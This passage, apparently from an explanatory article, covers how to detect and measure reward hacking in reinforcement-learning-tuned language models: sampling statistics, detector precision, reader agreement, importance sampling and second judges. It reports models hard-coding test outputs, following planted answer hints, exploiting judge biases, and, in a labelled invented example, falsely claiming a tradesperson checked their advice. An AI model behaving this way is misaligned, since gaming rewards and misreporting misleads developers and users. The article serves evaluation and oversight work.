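Changing the hint gave a separate way to identify exploits, which made it possible to score the detectors. One tuned model solved 75.2% of problems when the prompt contained the correct answer, 19.6% when it contained no hint and 1.3% when the hint was wrong. A model trained without the loophole solved about 27% in all three conditions. Once someone suspects a particular loophole, this test is simpler and more convincing than any of the detectors.

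The method can also help people decide what to read. In one run, the problem number matched the answer in about a quarter of the problems. The researchers divided the outputs into two groups according to the area under the curve and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the problem numbers, but it didn't do so when the researchers instead grouped the outputs by the verdicts of a model that had read the reasoning.

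The method works only if the model's answer depends on its chain of thought. One small model learned to skip its reasoning, so there was nothing to cut. On multiple-choice questions, a model can often guess the answer without reasoning, which also makes the curve hard to interpret. The method might miss an exploit that takes as much effort as an honest answer, such as a long essay full of empty claims. A model that has become much better at a task could also look suspicious because it reaches the right answer earlier, though the honestly trained models in these experiments kept a low score.

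### Planted exploits and natural ones

About half of the outputs in Quan and colleagues' tests contain an exploit, but the share in a real training run may be far lower. At a threshold of 50, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged about 89% of the outputs with exploits and 2.2% of the clean ones, so 98% of the outputs it flagged contained an exploit. If only 100 of 10,000 outputs contained an exploit, it would flag 89 of them and 218 clean outputs at the same rates, and only 29% of the flagged outputs would contain an exploit. People would still have to read the 307 flagged outputs, but that is much less work than reading all 10,000.

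Exploits can be rare when nobody asks for them. Jiang and colleagues told their agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary". When the tests were read-only, a first version of the prompt produced no cheating in 160 attempts, so they also told the agent that recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs would count as success. Without such encouragement, the rate of cheating was about 1%. An agent that hard-codes answers after being told that this is acceptable is arguably following instructions. A detector trained on such cases learns what hard-coding looks like, but it may do worse on an agent that has a reason to disguise it.

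Planted exploits also tend to be visible in a single output. Most of these experiments ask for a verdict on each transcript, and a deleted test or a copied answer is wrong wherever it appears. Some of the habits in the case reports are a problem only when they recur across many outputs. One smiling policeman in a cheerful story is fine, and so is one goblin in a metaphor. A detector that judged each output separately would correctly pass them all and miss the pattern.

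## How many outputs to read, which ones, and how to report the evidence together

Someone who reads a sample of outputs and finds no exploit may simply have been unlucky. Suppose a share p of all outputs contains the exploit. One random output then lacks it with probability 1 − p, and n independent random outputs all lack it with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If an exploit appears in a fraction p of outputs, a reader needs a random sample of at least log(0.05)/log(1 − p) outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

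| Prevalence | Chance that 50 outputs miss it | Outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 2,995 |

A person can read 299 short answers in a day or two. Few people will read 2,995 carefully.

### What it means to find nothing

The same formula gives an upper limit on prevalence when a search finds nothing. Medicine has a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event did not occur in n cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming zero mortality for their new operations. If 300 outputs contain no exploit, the limit is about 1%.

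The shortcut works for samples of more than about 30. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact upper limit, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. If ten outputs are all clean, the prevalence could still be as high as 26%. They also use the formula to plan studies. If a drug damages the hearing of 31% of patients, and seven patients given an added treatment all avoid damage, that is enough to conclude with 90% confidence that the treatment lowers the rate.

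All of these figures assume that the reader recognises the exploit. A reader who cannot recognise it will miss it in a sample of any size. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no harm. If a reader notices only half of the cases, the chance of missing a 1% exploit in 300 outputs rises from 5% to 22%, and the upper limit on its prevalence after finding none is about 2% instead of 1%.

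The formula also assumes independent outputs. Suppose an exploit appears in every answer to 1% of prompts and nowhere else. Reading ten outputs for each of 30 prompts means reading 300 outputs with only 30 chances to hit an affected prompt, so the risk of missing the exploit is 74%. Reading one output for each of 300 prompts takes the same effort and is more likely to find it.

### Choosing outputs by reward

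Exploits raise the reward, so high-reward outputs are a sensible place to look. If an exploit occurs in a share p of all outputs, and a share f of those cases falls in the top t of rewards, its rate there is p·f/t. For example, an exploit that occurs in 1% of outputs, and only in the top 5% by reward, has a rate of 20% within that top 5%. Reading 14 random outputs from the top 5% gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while a random sample of all outputs would need 299 for the same chance.

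The gain from reading the highest-reward outputs depends on where the exploit's rewards fall. If only 5% of the exploit's cases are in the top 5% of outputs by reward, reading there is no better than reading at random. It can be worse for an exploit that earns a small bonus, since its outputs may fall in the middle of the histogram, or for failed attempts, which earn little.

Reading only the highest-reward outputs also leaves most of the outputs unexamined. Suppose a checkpoint has produced 10,000 outputs, and a reader finds exploits in 10 of 50 outputs from the top 5%. The estimated rate in the top 5% is 20%, which adds 1 percentage point to the overall prevalence. The reader then finds none in 100 outputs from the other 95%. By the rule of three, the rate there could still be 3%, which would add nearly 3 points. The overall prevalence should therefore be reported as "about 1%, and possibly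 close to 4%". To lower the possible contribution from the other 95% to half a point, the reader would have to find no exploits in about 570 outputs from that group.

The first part is uncertain too. With 10 exploits in 50 outputs, the 95% interval for the exploit rate at the top runs from 10% to 34%, which contributes 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points to overall prevalence. Adding both upper limits gives about 4.5%, which is too pessimistic as a 95% limit because both parts would have to be at their upper limits at the same time. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the same warning about combining limits from the rule of three.

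### A constructed evaluation

Every number in this example is invented. A team has tuned a model to answer questions about household repairs. The reward is a judge model's score from 0 to 10. The team compares the supervised model with the checkpoints at steps 400 and 800. Each model produces five outputs for each of 2,000 held-out prompts, or 10,000 in total. The average rewards are 5.00, 5.80 and 6.50, respectively.

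#### Plotting and sampling

The team draws the three histograms with the same bins, using scores from the same judge. By step 400 the whole distribution has moved to the right. By step 800 it has moved a little further and developed a shoulder around 8.5. The shoulder could consist of excellent answers, so the team uses it only to decide which outputs to read first.

Two readers, Ana and Ben, receive 160 outputs from step 800. Forty come from the top 5% of rewards, forty from the middle 10%, forty from the bottom 5%, and forty from the prompts with the largest gains over the supervised model. The team pairs each output with the supervised model's output for the same prompt and shows them in random order, without model names or rewards. The readers write down any patterns they notice before the team reveals where each output came from.

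They list three patterns. Some answers claim that a qualified tradesperson has checked them, which is false. Others list the necessary tools before the first step, and a few recommend white vinegar. The false claim is distributed as follows:

| Source of the outputs from step 800 | Read | With the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 40 | 24 |
| Middle 10% | 40 | 2 |
| Bottom 5% | 40 | 0 |
| Largest gains | 40 | 22 |

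The claim appears in 48 of the 160 outputs (30%), but the team chose the 160 because they were likely to contain something odd, so the percentage is not an estimate of prevalence.

#### Counting on fresh outputs

Vinegar also looks suspicious, because it appears in six of the forty top outputs and none of the forty bottom ones. Chance alone would produce such a difference about once in 40 comparisons, but readers notice dozens of features in 160 answers, so they should expect one such coincidence. Testing a pattern on the same outputs that suggested it will tend to confirm it, whether or not it is real.

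The team therefore writes a definition of each pattern and generates one output from every checkpoint for each of 400 new prompts. For the false claim, the definition is "the answer states that a qualified person has checked or approved it". Advice to have an electrician check the work does not count.

| Pattern, in 400 fresh outputs | Supervised | Step 400 | Step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of a check | 0 | 10 | 50 |
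| List of tools first | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| White vinegar | 9 | 8 | 10 |

The vinegar was a coincidence. The tool lists have become much more common, but the team doesn't treat them as an exploit because both readers find them useful. The false claim appears in an estimated 12.5% of outputs at step 800, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 16%. None of the supervised outputs contains it, but it may still have been present before reinforcement learning, at a rate of up to about 0.75%.

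Published counts need the same care. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured exploit rates on programming problems for the base, supervised and RL-tuned versions of several models. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after supervised training and 17% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have amplified an existing habit, since an exploit that appears in 3% of outputs is common enough to be sampled and rewarded during training. The paper calls the 3% near-zero and suggests that reinforcement learning actively triggered the behaviour, but amplification would explain the rise equally well.

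#### Do the two readers agree?

Ana and Ben both read the 400 fresh outputs from step 800, without discussing them.

| | Ben: claim | Ben: no claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: claim | 44 | 8 |
| Ana: no claim | 6 | 342 |

They agree on 386 outputs, or 96.5%. Since most outputs are clean, much of this agreement could be chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

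Ana marked 13% of the outputs and Ben 12.5%, so chance agreement is 0.13 × 0.125 + 0.87 × 0.875 = 0.778, and κ is 0.84.

Agreement depends on the pattern as well as the readers, so it should be reported separately for each pattern. When Deshpande and colleagues ran the same models three times on the Patronus AI benchmark, the verdicts agreed perfectly on some types of exploit, but in only 70% of cases for manipulated style and 57% for manipulation of the running program. If readers disagree that often about a pattern, its definition probably needs rewriting before anyone counts the outputs that fit it.

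Ana and Ben then discuss their 14 disagreements and decide that six are real cases, four that Ana had marked and two that Ben had. These six and the 44 cases they had already agreed on make up the 50 in the table of counts.

Their separate lists also help estimate how many cases both of them missed, the way ecologists estimate an animal population from two catches. Ana found 48 real cases and Ben found 46, with 44 on both lists, so together they found 50. If they had searched independently, the estimated total would be about 48 × 46/44 = 50.2, so they would have missed hardly any. But readers tend to overlook the same well-hidden cases, which makes this estimate too low. It also leaves out any exploit that neither of them would recognise.

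#### Regrading and restating the average

The judge now regrades all 1,200 fresh outputs, with an added instruction to give no credit for claims that somebody has checked the answer. Wang and colleagues regraded only the flagged outputs from training, but regrading everything is worth the extra work here because it shows whether the new instruction also lowers the marks of clean answers.

It does, by 0.1 points on average. At step 800, the outputs with the false claim fall from 8.6 to 5.8 and the others from 6.2 to 6.1. (For simplicity, the fresh outputs have the same original averages as the first 10,000.)

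| Average reward | Supervised | Step 400 | Step 800 | Gain, supervised to step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original marks, all outputs | 5.00 | 5.80 | 6.50 | 1.50 |
| Original marks, outputs without the claim | 5.00 | 5.74 | 6.20 | 1.20 |
| Regraded, all outputs | 4.90 | 5.63 | 6.06 | 1.16 |

Leaving out the affected outputs is quick, but the remaining prompts may be easier or harder than those on which the model made the claim. Regrading avoids this problem because it keeps every prompt. With regrading, the exploit accounts for an estimated 0.34 points of the gain, just under a quarter. The interval for prevalence alone gives a range of about 0.24 to 0.43 points.

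So most of the improvement remains, including 0.43 of the 0.70 points gained between steps 400 and 800, but it is still measured by the same judge. As a last check, Ana and Ben compare unlabelled answers from the two RL-tuned checkpoints on 100 prompts and jointly prefer the step-800 answer on 55. The 95% interval runs from about 45% to 65%, so this comparison neither confirms nor contradicts the judge's scores. The team has good evidence of an exploit but only weak evidence that the last 400 steps helped. If the false claim is hard to remove, the step-400 checkpoint would be a reasonable choice.

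### One training run is one observation

All the counts in this example describe a single run. Reading more of its outputs gives a more precise picture of that model, but not of what the same recipe would produce with a different random seed, which changes the order of the data and the sampled outputs.

Jiang and colleagues repeated their training of a coding model with ten seeds for each of two settings, one without a penalty for detected exploits and one with a strong penalty. They classified each run by how it ended.

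| End of the run | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the tests | 7 | 2 |
| Honest | 1 | 7 |
| Collapsed (no solution passed) | 2 | 1 |

Anyone who ran each setting once would have had a 49% chance of seeing an exploiting model without the penalty and an honest one with it, and a 2% chance of seeing the reverse, which would have suggested that the penalty causes cheating. Even with ten seeds per setting, the difference between seven exploiting runs and two is not conclusive on its own (exact test, p = 0.07).

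Classifying runs as exploiting or honest also needs a cut-off. One penalised run passed the visible tests on 68% of problems and all tests on 35%, and counts as exploiting. Another, with rates of 52% and 27%, counts as honest. Reporting both pass rates for each seed lets readers apply a different cut-off.

Most teams cannot afford ten runs. If three seeds show no exploit, the exact formula still allows for exploits in up to 63% of runs. It is fairer to describe this result as "three runs without a known exploit" than as a property of the method.

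### Exploits too rare to sample

A model that answers millions of questions a day will regularly produce an exploit that occurs once in 250,000 outputs, but no team would find it by reading at random. If the exploit is already known, a program can search for it, but false alarms are an even bigger problem than at a prevalence of 1%. *The First Positive* (2022) shows that for an equally rare medical condition, a test with a false-positive rate of 1 in 13,000 produces positive results of which only 4.9% are real. At the same rates, a program searching a million outputs would flag about 81, of which about four would be real exploits, so reporting all 81 as exploits would overstate the prevalence twentyfold.

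For exploits that hardly ever appear, researchers have tried to make them more frequent and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. In 2026, EleutherAI, a research group, applied it to a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model and programming problems whose tests had planted weaknesses. The method has four steps:

1. Train a copy of the model on exploits, without any reasoning text.
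2. Let the copy reason about the problems, and keep the opening words of its reasoning.
3. Give each opening to the original model, let it continue, and record whether it exploits the test.
4. Multiply each success by p/q, where p is the probability that the original model would write this opening and q is the probability that the copy would, and average over all attempts.

If the copy writes an opening once in 10 attempts and the original model writes it once in a million, each success that follows that opening counts as only 0.00001 of a success. The result is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every opening that the original can. A single experiment can still be far off, as EleutherAI found when it also generated tens of thousands of ordinary outputs and counted the successes.

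| Training step | Estimated exploits per million outputs | Counted exploits per million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 6 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 25 | 310 | 11,000 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 100 | 1,100,000 | 440,000 |

Up to step 15, the estimates are too low by a factor of 60 to about 100,000. The count at step 1 is imprecise because it rests on a handful of exploits in around 10,000 attempts, but that imprecision is far too small to explain the gap. By step 100, the estimate exceeds one million per million, which is impossible for a true rate and shows how unstable the weights are.

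Much of the failure came from accidental exploits, which the estimate largely missed and which were more common than deliberate ones early on. The copied openings mention exploiting the test from the start, but 35 of the 56 exploits counted at step 15 followed reasoning that never mentioned it. In those cases, the model had been trying to solve the problem and wrote code that happened to pass the faulty test.

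The slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints was more useful than their level. It perfectly separated the six cases in which an exploit later passed 10% of outputs from the ten in which it did not. EleutherAI warns that this was an easy test. Most of the negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, and all the training was supervised, not reinforcement learning.

Estimates of zero are another common failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied single-token events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in models of one to four layers. Importance sampling over input texts often found no cases of the rarest events. The best method depended on how errors were weighted. A method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized more heavily, as they would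 be in a safety check, but their less biased method mostly did better when both errors were weighted equally.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that needs no separate model. It pauses the language model at intervals while the model writes many outputs at once, groups similar unfinished texts, copies texts in groups with few members and drops some from groups with many. Each text has a weight, and the total weight of each group stays the same, so the final estimate is correct on average.

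One test of the new method used toxic stories from a very small model. For one opening sentence, about a million ordinary samples gave an estimated probability of 12.4 in a million that the story would be toxic. With 14,336 samples, ordinary sampling would find no toxic story 84% of the time. The best version of the new method returned zero in only 2.9% of runs and averaged 12.9 in a million, though the spread between runs was larger than the estimate. The same samples can also be reused if the definition of the event changes, which helps when readers revise what counts as an exploit. But a program must be able to score the event, so someone must already have described it.

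For now, these estimates can show that a known exploit is becoming more likely, but not that an exploit is too rare to matter.

### Would a second automatic score be cheaper?

In the invented evaluation, Ana and Ben each read 1,520 texts if both do all the counting, which takes each of them about 25 hours at a minute per text. A second judge model could score all 30,000 original outputs with no human reading and far less sampling error. If its average score levelled off while the training reward kept rising, the team would know that something was wrong.

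Experiments support this use. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a judge, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. In runs where the model learned to exploit the bias, the training reward kept rising while the score from a judge without the planted bias fell or levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar gap between the training reward and scores from a panel of stronger judges, without planting a bias.

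The choice of second score matters, however. Some of the models with planted exploits scored almost as well as before on Arena-Hard, a general test of chat ability, so a developer using it as the second score would have seen little reason for concern. The clean judge worked well because it was designed without the planted bias, but nobody can guarantee that a second judge will lack the bias behind a real exploit. A second judge may also share the first one's mistakes, since the best models that Deshpande and colleagues tested agreed with each other about as often as a single model agreed with itself.

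A falling second score also doesn't show what went wrong. In the example, a second judge might have put the gain at 1.1 points instead of 1.5, but that score would not have given the team a reason to look for made-up electricians.

The objection is correct about the order of work. It makes sense to compute a second score for every output first, then read the outputs on which the two scores disagree most, along with some from the top, middle and bottom of the score range. If the scores agree, a reasonable minimum is 50 or 60 random outputs per checkpoint, which is enough to reveal an exploit that occurs in 5% of outputs and that neither score detects. Two readers can do a full count later, once the reading has revealed a pattern.

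### What a report should contain

- Reward histograms for the supervised model and each RL-tuned checkpoint, with the number of prompts, outputs per prompt, sampling settings and version of the reward model.
- The number of outputs people read, how they chose them, and whether they could see model names or rewards.
- A definition and at least one full example of every pattern they counted, including patterns that disappeared on fresh outputs.
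- The prevalence of each exploit on fresh outputs at every checkpoint, with an interval, or an upper limit if they found none.
- The agreement between two readers for each pattern.
- The average reward before and after regrading, and the effect of regrading on clean outputs.
- The number of training seeds, with separate results for each.
- A random sample of complete outputs, so that others can look for exploits the team missed.
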